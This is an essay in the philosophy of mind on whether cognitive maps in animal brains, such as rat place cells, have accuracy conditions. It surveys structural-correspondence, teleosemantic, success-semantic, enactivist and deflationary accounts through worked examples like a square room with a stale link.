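Greenberg, in *Map Semantics and the Geography of Meaning*, treats maps as a kind of picture. On his account, a picture has a content, which is how it shows things to be, and a target, which is the scene it is supposed to represent. It is accurate if its content fits its target. If you sketch your kitchen and put the window on the wrong side, the sketch is inaccurate even if it matches your neighbour's kitchen perfectly, because its target is your kitchen.

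Greenberg defines the content of a map as a set of pairs, each made up of a possible world and a viewpoint in that world. A viewpoint has a position, an orientation and a time. The set contains every pair for which the map would be accurate. The target is normally one pair, and the map is accurate if and only if that pair is in the set. So accuracy is all-or-nothing, which fits Burge's way of distinguishing accuracy from truth better than Crane's.

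The target includes a time, so a map of Vermont in 1800 can be accurate even though Vermont has changed. This helps to clarify whether the rat that runs to the empty end of the passage has an out-of-date map or a correct record of last week. In Greenberg's terms, the map can have the same content either way, but it is accurate if its target is the passage last week and inaccurate if its target is the passage tonight. A mapmaker can choose the target of a printed map and state it in the title. Something else must fix the target of the rat's map, and until we know what, we can't say whether the map is wrong.

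To judge whether a map is accurate, we also need to know which features of the target it represents. Rescorla and others have suggested that a map is accurate only if distances on it are proportional to distances in the world. Greenberg objects that this fails on hilly ground. Suppose point A is 120 metres from point B horizontally and 50 metres below it, so they are 130 metres apart in a straight line. Point C is 125 metres from B on level ground. An ordinary map shows A as closer to B than C is, although A is really further away. This doesn't make the map inaccurate, because it represents only horizontal distances. Greenberg therefore proposes that a map is accurate if we could produce it by projecting the landscape onto a flat surface from the right viewpoint.

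A landscape can be projected in many ways, so Greenberg holds that a map is accurate or inaccurate only relative to a system of mapping. Someone who understands the Mercator projection can use a Mercator map to calculate the true size of Greenland. Similarly, a lopsided pattern of activity in a rat's brain can accurately represent a square room, depending on the rule that connects the pattern to places.

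### The argument from scientific practice

All these accounts assume that internal states have correctness conditions. Burge argues that the science of perception gives us good reason to think some do. Light from a small object nearby can form the same pattern on the retina as light from a large object further away. Psychologists try to explain how the visual system settles on one of these possibilities, and why it sometimes settles on the wrong one, as in illusions. They describe the resulting state as, say, a perception of a large object ten metres away, which implies that the state is correct only if there is such an object at that distance. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge thinks these explanations would not work without such conditions. By contrast, we can explain how a thermostat works just as well without saying that it represents the temperature.

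Burge thinks the clearest sign of perception is constancy, the capacity to represent something as the same when the stimulation it causes changes greatly. For example, people can see a plate as round even when they look at it from an angle. He also argues that accuracy is different from usefulness. Suppose an animal's system for detecting predators often goes off when there are none, and running away makes the animal stronger. The false alarms are inaccurate but good for the animal.

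Rescorla makes a similar argument from Bayesian models of perception, in which the perceptual system assigns probabilities to hypotheses about its surroundings. According to *Reifying Representations* (2018), UC Irvine's summary of a talk he gave, he treats talk of mental representations, such as cognitive maps, as a way of classifying mental states by the representational capacities they use. If he is right, scientists who say that a rat has a map of a maze are already classifying its state by what it represents. Place cells lend this some support because their firing doesn't depend on which way the rat is facing, which is at least similar to a perceptual constancy.

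Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, objects that this research can't show that perception's function is to represent the world accurately, because it assumes this from the start. David Marr, who founded the approach to vision on which Burge relies, held that vision is for finding out what is where. Researchers in a rival field called active vision think it is for guiding action. They have designed systems that can, for instance, steer a camera to follow a suspect without identifying what the camera is following. Both approaches have succeeded, so success alone does not favour Marr's assumption.

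She also doubts that constancies show what Burge thinks they do. If people saw sizes exactly as they are, the walls of a corridor would not seem to converge. In an experiment published in 1902, Franz Hillebrand asked people to arrange hanging threads into two walls that looked parallel, and they set the walls further apart at greater distances. In later experiments, people tended to underestimate the size of distant objects when asked how big they looked, but not when asked how big they really were. Children who couldn't yet reason about the effects of distance gave the same answer to both questions. Springle concludes that people probably correct for distance by judgement rather than perception.

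These experimenters used a standard of accuracy when they compared apparent sizes with real ones, but that standard could be theirs and not the visual system's. The philosopher Frances Egan takes a similar view of content in general, treating it as a gloss on a scientific theory and not as part of the theory.

Springle suggests that perceptions are more like instructions than descriptions, and so can be appropriate or inappropriate rather than accurate or inaccurate. An instruction is appropriate if following it in the circumstances would meet the animal's need. She notes that scientists who study how frogs catch prey rarely say what a neuron represents, but do discuss whether a response is appropriate. On this view, the rat in the passage might have an internal instruction to run to the end. Tonight that instruction is inappropriate because following it won't get the rat any food, but nothing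 in the rat is false or inaccurate.

This works better for a frog snapping at a fly than for an animal with a map. On O'Keefe and Nadel's theory, a rat uses one map for many purposes, so the map can't be an instruction to do any one thing. If we treated it instead as a large set of instructions, one for each need and starting point, moving the water would make many of them inappropriate at once. The obvious explanation is that they all depend on a single record of the water's location.

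## The view that a map's correctness comes from how it is used

Some philosophers explain the correctness of a map in the brain by how the animal uses it. On their view, the map's correctness condition is what the world has to be like for the animal to get what it needs by using the map that way.

### Structural correspondence

Suppose a square room has a feeding place in each corner, A, B, C and D in order, and a large tank in the middle. An animal has a place cell for each corner. When it walks straight from one corner to another, the two cells fire in quick succession and a link forms between them. Activity in one cell later tends to set off the other. The animal has walked along all four sides, so it has the links A–B, B–C, C–D and A–D. Then someone builds a wall between A and D. The animal has not been that way since, so it still has the A–D link.

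The links bear a structural correspondence to the room, which means that we can pair the cells with places in a way that preserves a pattern of relations. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines this formally. Let *V* be a relation between vehicles and *H* a relation between things in the world. Let *f* be a function that pairs each vehicle with one of those things and leaves none of them out. There is a structural correspondence between *V* and *H* if and only if, for every pair of vehicles *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ:

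*V*(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) ↔ *H*(*f*(*v*ᵢ), *f*(*v*ⱼ))

In the example, *V* means having a link, and *H* means having a direct way through on the ground. The formula then requires two cells to be linked exactly when the animal can walk straight between their corners.

| Corners | Link between the cells? | Direct way through? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | Yes |
| B and C | Yes | Yes |
| C and D | Yes | Yes |
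| A and D | Yes | No, because of the wall |
| A and C | No | No, because of the tank |
| B and D | No | No, because of the tank |

The correspondence was exact until the wall went up, and now it fails for one of the six pairs. But correspondence alone can't explain why the links represent the room or what makes them wrong, because correspondences are too easy to find. Shea's example is a group of macaques in which some dominate others. Four macaques can be paired with four coins in 24 ways. In any of these pairings, we can say that one coin "outranks" another if its macaque dominates the other coin's macaque, and the coins then correspond perfectly to the hierarchy. Yet nobody could learn anything about the macaques by looking at the coins.

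The mathematician Max Newman made the general point in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell's argument that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Newman said that any collection of things has every structure that its number of members allows, because a relation, in the logician's sense, can be any list of pairs. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, concludes from this that if correspondence were enough for representation, any structure would be a representation, and what it represented would be radically indeterminate.

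Newman's problem also threatens to make error impossible. Let *H\** be the relation that holds between A and B, B and C, C and D, and A and D, and between no other corners. The animal's links correspond exactly to *H\**, whether or not the wall is there. If we can choose any relation, we can always choose one that makes the map right. A theory of content therefore has to explain why the links are about ways through and not about *H\**.

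### Exploitation

Shea restricts both sides of the correspondence. Later processing in the animal has to respond systematically to the relation between the vehicles, and the relation in the world has to matter to the animal's tasks. He points out that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded, under some pairing, to the towns, mountains and rivers of India before the Survey of India. The survey was still a great achievement because it produced sheets of paper on which people could easily see distances, and those distances corresponded to distances on the ground that the colonial government cared about.

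A correspondence that meets both conditions is exploitable. The animal exploits it only if the correspondence also helps to explain how the animal performs its tasks. Shea counts an outcome as a task if the animal can produce it in a range of circumstances, and if natural selection, learning from feedback or the animal's own survival has helped to sustain the behaviour that produces it. Returning to a place where the animal has found food is a clear example.

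The explanation must also be direct. Suppose the links between a rat's place cells matched differences in brightness between places even better than they matched distances. Brightness would explain the rat's success only because brightness was correlated with distance, so the links would not represent brightness.

Having place cells is not enough for exploitation in this sense. A rat could learn to press a lever whenever the cell for a certain corner fired, without using any relation between that cell and the others. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. We could define a relation between the calls that corresponds to how high off the ground each predator usually is, but the monkeys respond to each call separately and don't use that relation.

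Place cells also fire in sequences when a rat is resting or about to set off, which suggests that rats do use relations between the cells. Some of these sequences correspond to routes the rat is about to take to food. Shea supposes that the rat runs through several sequences and follows the shortest. If the animal in the square room plans this way, it compares two routes from A to the food at D, one with a single step and one with three steps through B and C. It chooses the single step, and the wall blocks its way.

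In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga (2026) shows that philosophers have also used "exploitation" in a weaker sense. Suppose a cricket has a cell that switches on when it detects a bat's ultrasound. The relation between the cell's two firing rates corresponds to a relation between the frequencies of ultrasound and ordinary noise. The cricket escapes bats because the cell is in the right state at the right time, so it exploits the correspondence in this weaker sense. But the cricket never uses the relation between the two states. Someone who travels from Paris to Berlin with a map of Europe does use the relations between the dots, and an animal that plans by comparing chains of links uses the relations between those links. Artiga doubts that even the stricter definition, which requires using such relations, will pick out a kind of representation important to science.

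Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, interpret exploitation causally. They use James Woodward's account of causation, on which one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else that matters, would change the second. They imagine researchers distorting the links between the place cells of a rat in a familiar maze by a known amount. If the rat exploits the similarity between its map and the maze, it should get worse at finding food in proportion to the distortion.

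Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer the objection that the change in the rat's brain would cause the failure and that similarity is irrelevant. They say the state of the brain explains what the rat does but not whether it succeeds. In the square room, we could get the animal to D either by removing the A–D link, so that it goes the long way round, or by knocking down the wall and leaving the brain alone. Both repairs succeed because they make the map and the room match.

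They take success to be whatever the mechanism has the function of doing, such as navigating, whereas Shea looks at the history of the outcome. Many others agree on the general idea. Williams, who applies it to language models, quotes a summary by Lee and Calder, on which a structural representation explains what a system does when:

- the system undertakes a task, such as getting to a place;
- the outcome depends on a component whose structure resembles that of things relevant to the task; and
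- success depends on how close the resemblance is.

### What the stale link gets wrong

According to Shea, when two place cells activate each other, they represent that their locations are close together. Taken literally, this makes the A–D link correct, since the wall hasn't moved either corner. But his demand for a direct explanation supports a different reading. Being close in a straight line helped the animal only because it could walk along that line, and planning by links succeeds only if there is a clear path between linked locations. The A–D link therefore represents a clear path between A and D, and it is wrong because the wall blocks that path.

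The link's content depends on success, but the link can still be wrong, because its content comes from the animal's whole history of planning by links and not from its latest run. That history also rules out *H\**. The animal reached its food on earlier runs because it could walk between the corners, not because the corners were on an arbitrary list of pairs.

This explanation doesn't require a sentence in the animal's head or a prior notion of truth. The resulting condition is all-or-nothing, since a way through either exists or doesn't. But if the animal also uses the time between one cell's firing and the next to compare the lengths of routes, its map can be more or less accurate about distance. On this view, whether a map has truth conditions or accuracy conditions may depend on what the animal uses it for.

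The view also offers a way to decide how precise a map's content is without leaving the choice to an experimenter. Shea's rough test is to ask, for each correspondence that might give the content, how much the animal's chances of success would rise if the correspondence held more exactly, and fall if it held less exactly. The best candidate is the one that makes the most difference. A rat choosing between routes of two and three metres needs to represent more than that both are "quite long", but would gain almost nothing from representing their lengths to the millimetre. Shea accepts that several slightly different scales may do equally well, and that the content is then indeterminate between them.

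How a map is used may also determine which place it is about. In *Similarity-Based Cognition*, Segundo-Ortin and Hutto point out that a map of Sydney might also mirror the layout of New York to some degree. They deny that such similarities have any content in themselves, and they describe two ways to choose between the cities. A map may be about whatever its user is using it to deal with, or about whatever it was selected for dealing with in the past. The first answer explains why the rat that runs to the empty end of the passage has an out-of-date map rather than a correct record of last week. The rat is using the map to deal with the passage tonight.

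The two answers can conflict. Suppose someone moves a trained rat to a maze that looks the same but has its food in a different arm. If the map is about the maze the rat is in now, it puts the food in the wrong place. If it is about the maze where the rat learned it, the map is accurate, but the rat is mistaken about which maze it is in.

### Biological function

The philosopher Ruth Millikan based content on biological function in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). On her theory, a thing's function is roughly what its ancestors did that explains why things of that kind still exist. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, not because they thumped. One mechanism produces a representation and another consumes it. The representation's content depends on what must be true for the consumer to perform its function in the way evolution favoured.

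Her best-known example is the honeybee's dance. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the angle and duration of part of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of the nectar. The bees that follow the dance are its consumers. The function of their flights is to get nectar, and in the past the flights succeeded when there was nectar at the place that corresponded to the dance. A dance is therefore wrong if there is no nectar at that place. Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, describes error on theories of this kind as malfunction, but a dance can be wrong even if no part of a bee has broken down, for example because a farmer mowed the field after the dancer left it.

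Evolution can't have selected a rat's map of a new maze, because none of the rat's ancestors had that map. Millikan answers that evolution selected a way of making representations, and that this fixes the content of each new one. Shea adds that learning can also create functions. If a rat finds food at the end of a passage for a week, its behaviour can acquire the function of getting there, regardless of its ancestors' history.

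Shea also gives the consumer no special role. When a resting rat plans a route, the firing of one place cell affects behaviour only in combination with the firing of many others. If we looked only at the final output, we could work out what the finished plan represents, but not what each link contributed. Shea therefore assigns content to the parts according to their role in the calculation. This lets us say that the animal in the square room is right about three links and wrong about the fourth.

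Theories based on function often leave it unclear exactly what a state represents, and Pesonen thinks this problem remains unsolved even for simple cases after decades of work. When a frog snaps at a fly, the signal in its brain might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". The links in the square room are unclear in the same way, because the animal's history fits both "there is a way through" and "nothing solid stands in the way". If someone replaced the wall with a deep pit, the A–D link would be wrong on the first reading and right on the second. If the animal has never met a pit, its past may not be enough to determine which reading is correct.

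### Expectations that an animal can check

Miłkowski (2015), in *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms*, argues that a state must correspond to the world and guide behaviour, and that the animal must also be able to detect its own errors. He calls the conditions under which a content is correct its satisfaction conditions, and he thinks they arise when an animal forms an expectation and then checks it.

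When a rat stops at a difficult point in a maze, its place cells fire in sequences for places ahead of it, usually less than a metre away. On the theory Miłkowski adopts, the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in reward, evaluates the outcome the sequence leads the rat to expect. If the rat goes there and gets no reward, the ventral striatum signals the difference between the expected and actual outcomes. In Miłkowski's view, the content of the expectation is true or false, but the firing pattern that carries it and the pattern's similarity to the maze are not.

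This excludes many simple devices. A Watt governor controls a steam engine with a pair of spinning balls, which rise as the engine speeds up and close the steam valve. It reacts to each change in speed, but it never checks whether its last adjustment was right. Likewise, a mousetrap doesn't detect a mistake when it catches someone's finger.

One objection is that the rat's brain only compares one internal signal with another, which was also the difficulty with O'Keefe and Nadel's misplace units. Miłkowski replies that rewards matter to the animal's survival, so a reward signal is more than a sign of a mismatch. A thirsty rat could correctly predict, without any mismatch, that it would die of thirst, but real rats look for water.

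This reply gives the check a purpose, but a missing reward reveals very little about what went wrong. The animal that meets the wall doesn't get the food at D. It would also have missed the food if it had mistaken B for A at the start, or if another animal had eaten the food first. The check can show that a plan has failed, but something else has to determine what each link represents. Miłkowski also admits that researchers know little about how the brain connects expected rewards with particular actions.

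### Success semantics

Ramsey, who described beliefs as maps by which we steer, also suggested how success might determine what a belief is about. In "Facts and Propositions" (1927), he discussed a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so we might call the chicken's behaviour a belief that they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte developed this idea into a general theory, success semantics, in the 1990s. On this theory, a belief's truth-condition is whatever guarantees the success of the actions that the belief and the believer's desires would together cause. Bence Nanay later applied the theory to perceptual states that guide action. He thinks these states can be accurate or inaccurate without being propositions.

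The difficulty is that a belief can guarantee an action's success only if it covers everything that success depends on. An animal going from A to D needs a way through, but it also needs there to be no trapdoor and no cat. If its belief must cover all of these, every failure will show that it believed something false. *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, by Dokic and Engel, replies that success depends on a set of beliefs that are true together, and that the agent doesn't have to represent every possible obstacle explicitly. That may be reasonable for a person, who would say if asked that they had assumed there was no trapdoor, but it is harder to believe of a rat that has never encountered one.

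Structural correspondence deals with this better. There has never been a trapdoor between A and B or between A and C, yet the cells for A and B are linked and those for A and C are not. The pattern of links therefore doesn't match the absence of trapdoors, but it did match where there was a way through until the wall went up. Shea also asks only what explains an animal's past successes, not what would guarantee future ones.

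Another difficulty concerns beliefs held with less than full confidence. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* gives the example of Ida, who is only 50 per cent confident of something and accepts a bet that pays her $500 if it is false and costs her nothing if it is true. Her action succeeds if the belief is false, so success is a poor guide to what she believes. Defenders of the theory reply that the belief's content is whatever would guarantee success if she believed it fully, but the paper rejects this. A map could raise a similar problem. If the A–D link were weak and the animal went round by B and C to be safe, it would reach D whether or not the direct way was open.

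### Maps that are useful but inaccurate

If correctness comes from use, a useful map may seem unable to be inaccurate. Some useful maps only appear to be counterexamples. The map of the London Underground distorts the distances between stations, but passengers use it to find the order of the stations and where to change trains. They don't rely on the distances, so on this view the map doesn't represent them and isn't wrong about them.

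In other cases the inaccuracy itself helps. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski note that good maps simplify and distort, and they expect maps in the brain to do the same. A map that included everything would take too long to build and use. A model that fits past experience too closely can also predict the future less well, because it includes accidents that won't happen again. They conclude that greater similarity leads to greater success only up to a point. Beyond that point, more similarity could make a map less useful.

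Suppose an animal's map marks a snake's den five metres closer to a path than it really is, and this keeps the animal safely away. If the animal uses the marker only to avoid snakes, a theory based on use gives us little reason to call it misplaced, because we could equally say that it correctly shows the edge of the dangerous area. But if the animal also uses the den as a landmark for finding water, the den's real position explains its success in doing so. The marker is then five metres out, even though the error makes the animal safer. So the view allows a map to be both useful and inaccurate, but most clearly when the map has more than one use.

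A representation doesn't have to be correct often. Prey animals often dart away from noises when there is no predator. Shea points out that the behaviour persists because of the rare occasions when there is one, so those are the occasions that count towards the representation's content.

Pesonen draws a more radical conclusion from the usefulness of inaccurate models. Scientists model predator and prey populations with equations that leave out many facts about real animals and add features that real animals don't have. Taken literally, these models are false, but they support good predictions and explanations. Pesonen proposes understanding mental representation in the same way, in terms of inference and adequacy for purpose instead of reference and truth. On this proposal, almost anything can represent almost anything if it is adequate for its user's purpose. Scientists can decide what their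 models represent, but a mind can't, so Pesonen appeals to learning to explain how a mind acquires and selects its models.

Pesonen writes mainly about human concepts, but we can apply the proposal to the square room. The animal's map is adequate for getting from B to C and inadequate for getting from A to D. For a trip from A to C, the map shows two two-step routes, one through B and one through D, and whether the animal arrives depends on which it happens to choose. Under this proposal, there is no further question of whether the map as a whole is true.

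That describes the animal's prospects better than calling the whole map false does. But we can still ask why the map is adequate for one trip and not for another. The obvious answer is that there is a way through between B and C, as the map shows, but none between A and D, where the map also shows one. Giving that answer means calling one link right and the other wrong, so adequacy for purpose seems to depend on correctness rather than replace it. A pragmatist can accept that the map's match with the room explains the animal's success here, but deny that such a match is what makes something a representation.

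### Whether success presupposes correctness

Explaining correctness by success would be circular if success meant acting on a correct map. But we can describe a rat's success as getting food, and explain why food matters in terms of survival and learning, without mentioning content. Shea avoids this circularity because he defines an exploitable correspondence by what the animal's processing responds to and what matters to its tasks, neither of which depends on what the vehicles represent.

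Success semantics has more trouble avoiding the circle with people. For a person, success usually means getting what they want, and desires have content too. Someone who wants a quiet holiday succeeds only if the holiday is quiet. The theory therefore also has to explain what gives a desire its content, and it can't do so by relying on people's true beliefs about how to satisfy that desire.

Even if the view isn't circular, it may have trouble explaining success. *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* points out that success semantics explains the truth of beliefs by the success of actions. But we ordinarily say that someone found the station because their map was right. Peter Godfrey-Smith objected in 1996 that if content is too closely tied to success, it can't explain success, just as calling a pill a sleeping pill doesn't explain why it puts people to sleep. Fisher replies in *Representational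 Content and the Keys to Success* that content can explain success on such theories, and that it needs a close link with success to do so.

The objection is strongest if a map is correct whenever acting on it works. Shea's theory distinguishes correctness from success. The links in the square room get their content from many earlier runs. If the animal gets from B to C tonight, that is partly because there is a way through tonight, which is a fact about the room that could have been otherwise. An animal with a correct map can also slip on a wet floor and never arrive, and the rat in the corridor reached its food with a wrong map because its two errors cancelled out.

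On Shea's theory, a map can be wrong on most nights, but not on all the occasions that gave it its content. If the links in an animal's map had never matched the ways through, and the animal had always reached its food by luck, the links would not represent ways through.

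## The view that internal maps have no content, or only in the theorist's description

Shea's theory picks out which correspondence gives a map its content, but sceptics ask why any correspondence should give a map content at all. When the animal in the square room follows its A–D link and runs into the wall, we can explain the collision by saying that activity in one cell set off the other, which made the animal head straight for D, and a wall stood in the way. A sceptic thinks this explanation is complete and that calling the link wrong is only our way of describing it.

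People often confuse three claims in this debate: that maps in the brain have no content, that they have content but it explains nothing the animal does, and that they have content only relative to an interpreter. A coin's date is real, but it doesn't explain why a vending machine accepts the coin, because the machine responds only to size and weight. The coin's value depends on how people treat it, but it does explain why a baker hands over a loaf. Similarly, a map's content could be real and explain nothing, or depend on an interpreter and still explain something.

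### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin believe that basic forms of cognition have no content. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), they challenged their opponents to explain where content comes from, and called this the hard problem of content. Theories of content often start from correlations between an internal state and its surroundings, and add that the state has a biological function. Hutto and Myin argue that correlation and biological function can't explain how anything comes to be correct or incorrect.

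Segundo-Ortin and Hutto use the tides to illustrate the problem. The height of the tide varies with the position of the moon, so someone who knows this can look at the sea and make a claim about the moon. If the claim is false, the person is wrong, but the sea isn't. They think structural correspondence works the same way. A neuroscientist can use the correspondence between a rat's place cells and a maze to make claims about the maze, but it doesn't follow that the cells themselves are accurate or inaccurate.

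One reply is that the rat uses the correspondence between its brain and the maze, whereas the sea makes no use of its correlation with the moon. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto accept that such a correspondence can help to explain an animal's success, but they deny that it therefore has content. They imagine a device that tries one key after another in a lock until one turns. The device's success depends on a key matching the lock, and it responds to mismatches, but a key that doesn't fit is not a false statement about the lock.

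This example is a good objection to the philosopher Jonny Lee, who argued that we have reason to attribute accuracy conditions to a system that adjusts its behaviour when an internal structure fails to match its task. It is a weaker objection to Shea, because the device tries one key at a time and never uses any relation between the keys, whereas the animal in the square room compares chains of links. The keys therefore don't meet Shea's conditions for exploitation, so the example can't show that those conditions are too weak.

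Segundo-Ortin and Hutto also object that biological function can explain which things an animal's responses are aimed at, but not how the animal represents those things. They think real content has to represent a thing under one description rather than another, and the frog's evolutionary history doesn't determine whether the frog represents its target as a fly or as food.

The A–D link would also fail this test, because the animal's history fits two readings of the link. But when there is a wall, the link is wrong on both readings. So a state can be clearly wrong in a particular situation even if its exact content is unclear. Someone who still denies that the state has content is requiring it to be as precise as a sentence, and defenders of maps never claimed that maps are that precise.

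### Whether place cells plan routes

Some philosophers try to avoid the hard problem of content by arguing that a structure in the brain is a representation if the brain uses it as a map, whether or not anyone can explain its content. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto reply that being like a map isn't enough, because everything is like a map in some respect. The brain would have to use the structure much as a person uses a map to plan a route.

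The best evidence for planning comes from place cells that fire in sequence before a rat moves. In an experiment Johnson and Redish published in 2007, when rats paused at a junction, the sequences ran down one arm of the maze and then the other. But as Johnson and Redish said themselves, this is planning only if another part of the brain evaluates the two routes and the result affects where the rat goes. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto argue that nobody has shown how or where this happens. They prefer the philosopher Shaun Gallagher's suggestion that the early firing is part of the action itself rather than a model the rat consults before acting.

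Gallagher's suggestion fits a sequence for the path the rat then takes. It is harder to apply to a sequence for the path the rat doesn't take, since a rat that turns left has not begun to turn right. Miłkowski's theory that the brain evaluates each sequence covers both, but it doesn't explain how the evaluation leads to action. The sequences are therefore evidence of planning, but not proof. Experimenters would have better evidence if they altered the sequences and the rats' choices changed to match.

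*Neural Representations Unobserved* questions whether place cells correspond to places in the way a map requires. Each part of a map should stand for one thing, but place cells also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events. If a cell stands for both a corner and a smell, it is unclear what its link to another cell represents. The paper accepts that a map can have a few ambiguous parts, such as a dot that stands for both Paris and Rome, but argues that nearly every part is ambiguous in the brain, which is too much ambiguity for a map.

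This argument assumes that a cell must stand for the same thing on every occasion. But the letter *x* can stand for a distance in one equation and a time in the next without making either equation ambiguous, and a cell's role might likewise depend on what the rat is doing. Researchers can still work out a rat's position from its place cells, so the cells' other responses don't obscure the information about place. This doesn't show what the rat's own brain does with that information.

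### Egan's deflationary account

The philosopher William Ramsey proposed that a state is a mental representation only if it has content and plays its part in cognition because of that content. Hutto doubts that maps in the brain have content. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, accepts talk of content but rejects the requirement that content play a causal role.

She starts with a machine that adds. We group the machine's physical states into types, which are its vehicles, and then use a function *f* to pair each vehicle with a number. The machine adds if, whenever it is in states *s*₁ and *s*₂, they cause it to go into a state *s*₃ such that:

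*f*(*s*₃) = *f*(*s*₁) + *f*(*s*₂)

If *s*₁ stands for 2 and *s*₂ for 3, the machine goes into the state that stands for 5. It does so because of the physical properties of its states, and would do the same if nobody had ever paired them with numbers.

Egan gives path integration as an example of a function that a navigating brain computes. Suppose a rat leaves its nest and walks three metres east and then four metres north. If we write each movement as metres east followed by metres north, a mechanism in the rat's brain computes:

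(3, 0) + (0, 4) = (3, 4)

Reversing the result gives (−3, −4), the straight line home, which is five metres long. Egan's "theory proper" specifies the function that the mechanism computes, the steps it takes to compute it and the structures involved. It also includes facts about the rat's normal surroundings, such as how the mechanism's inputs vary with the rat's movements.

This is enough to explain why the rat gets home, and can also explain why it sometimes fails. Suppose the floor moves and carries the rat a metre east without its noticing. The mechanism adds its inputs as usual, but they no longer match the rat's movements, so the rat ends up a metre east of the nest.

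This explanation doesn't mention what the rat represents. We can add that the rat's brain misrepresented the direction of the nest, but Egan regards that as a gloss, an informal description that connects the theory to our original question of how a rat knows its way home. A gloss also helps researchers keep track of a complicated process, or stands in for a part of the theory that they haven't worked out yet. But she writes that "content doesn't causally explain anything".

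Theorists choose a gloss to suit their purposes. They may say that a state of a frog's brain represents a fly if they want to know how the frog fits into its environment, or a small dark moving thing if they want to know how its visual system works. In her Brains Blog precis of her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan adds that mental states have accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss.

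Egan therefore thinks content explains nothing and depends partly on a theorist's purposes. But she doesn't think representations are fictions, because the vehicles are real and have effects whether or not anyone interprets them. She offers this view as a way to avoid the hard problem, since a theory that leaves content out doesn't have to explain where content comes from. Hutto and Myin reply in *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* that if such arguments succeed, they give us reason to think some cognition has no content. That seems right, because if the rat's map is accurate or inaccurate only relative to a theorist's gloss, it has no correctness condition of its own.

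The philosopher William Bechtel objects that research on place cells aims to find out what the cells represent, so content can't be only a gloss. Egan replies that the researchers discovered what makes the cells fire and how their firing affects behaviour, and that saying the cells represent places adds nothing to this. She responds to Rescorla's argument from Bayesian models of perception by pointing out that those models don't yet specify the internal structures and processes that do the computing, so we can't tell whether content would be part of the finished theory or only a gloss on it.

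In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies argue that scientists can't find the vehicles without assigning content to them. A vehicle might be the rate at which one cell fires, the timing of its firing, or the activity of a whole population of cells. To decide which, experimenters guess what a signal represents, look for activity that correlates with it, then revise their ideas about both the vehicle and its content. Mace and Roskies think it is inconsistent to treat the vehicles as real while leaving content out of the theory. They concede that a finished theory might describe only causes, but say this would ignore how scientists arrived at it. But Egan already accepts that content helps scientists make discoveries, and its usefulness to them doesn't show that a rat's map has content.

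Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, disputes the inference that content depends on our purposes because it is unclear. We may not be able to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, but they could still represent something, and some accounts of what they represent are better than others. How plausible an account is depends on how the mechanism works and on the toad's environment. Likewise, nobody's purposes could make the A–D link represent the colour of the walls.

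Orlandi also asks why treating a system as computing a certain function predicts its behaviour so well, and thinks a realist can answer that its states really have content. Egan can answer that the system's states vary with its surroundings in ways that make the computation useful. Shea builds his account of content from similar facts. He thinks they determine what a map represents, at least roughly, whereas Egan thinks they leave a choice that only a theorist's purposes can settle.

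### Who reads the map?

The philosopher Fred Dretske remarked that a recipe for a cake can't list a cake among its ingredients, not even a small one. In *Are Neurocognitive Representations 'Small Cakes'?* (2025), Guest and Martin argue that theories of cognitive maps break this rule. A paper map is useful only to someone who can read it, so if a rat navigates by a map in its brain, something in the brain has to read that map. If the reader is like a tiny navigator, we have to explain how it navigates, and if it uses another map, that map needs a reader too. Guest and Martin think that in practice the reader is the scientist, who finds a pattern in the brain that matches the maze and then treats the pattern as an explanation.

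They also argue that the cognitive map, as researchers now use the idea, supplies neither a function nor a mechanism. The term is often just another name for the hippocampus or for the ability to navigate, and renaming something doesn't explain it. Place cells don't supply the mechanism, because their firing also needs to be explained. A correlation isn't enough to show that one thing represents another. The temperature and dampness of a brick in a wall correlate with the weather, but few people would say the brick represents the weather.

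Shea's exploitation requirement excludes the brick, which doesn't use the correlation for anything. The regress also stops if the brain can use a map without an inner navigator who understands it. Suppose the animal in the square room is at A and wants the food at D. Activity starts in the cell for D and spreads from cell to linked cell. When it reaches the cell for A, the animal heads for the corner whose cell passed the activity on. With the A–D link, the activity comes straight from D's cell, so the animal heads for D. Without that link, it arrives through C and then B, so the animal heads for B.

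Guest and Martin would answer that a procedure can work without being the one the brain uses. They want to know where the map comes from and what computations the brain performs on it. They quote Russell Epstein and colleagues, who point out that a useful cognitive map needs one mechanism to connect it to things the animal can perceive and another to plan routes. Guest and Martin say nobody has found these mechanisms yet.

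That is a fair complaint about an unfinished theory, but the theory isn't just a new name for navigation, because O'Keefe and Nadel's version has implications for rats with a damaged hippocampus that could have turned out false. Guest and Martin would accept cognitive maps as vehicles, as long as researchers specified how they work. They object to treating a map's content as an explanation, not to the idea that brains represent things.

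### Tolman's maps as diagrams

Many psychologists and philosophers credit Tolman with showing that psychology can't do without internal representations. Delmore thinks they have misread him, and that he was an instrumentalist who used theoretical terms to predict behaviour, not to name things in the head. On this reading, a cognitive map was a psychologist's picture of the causes that come between a stimulus and a response.

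Delmore finds some of the clearest evidence in Tolman's later writing. In 1959 Tolman called notions such as beliefs, expectancies and representations "merely an aid to thinking". He hardly mentioned maps after 1948. In a 1949 article in memory of the psychologist Kurt Lewin, he labelled a diagram "cognitive map", but it showed a person whom punishment keeps from sexual activity, and who directs the resulting aggression at an out-group to gain social approval. The paths in the diagram lead to goals rather than places. "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" similarly ends by blaming social problems such as racism on maps that are too narrow.

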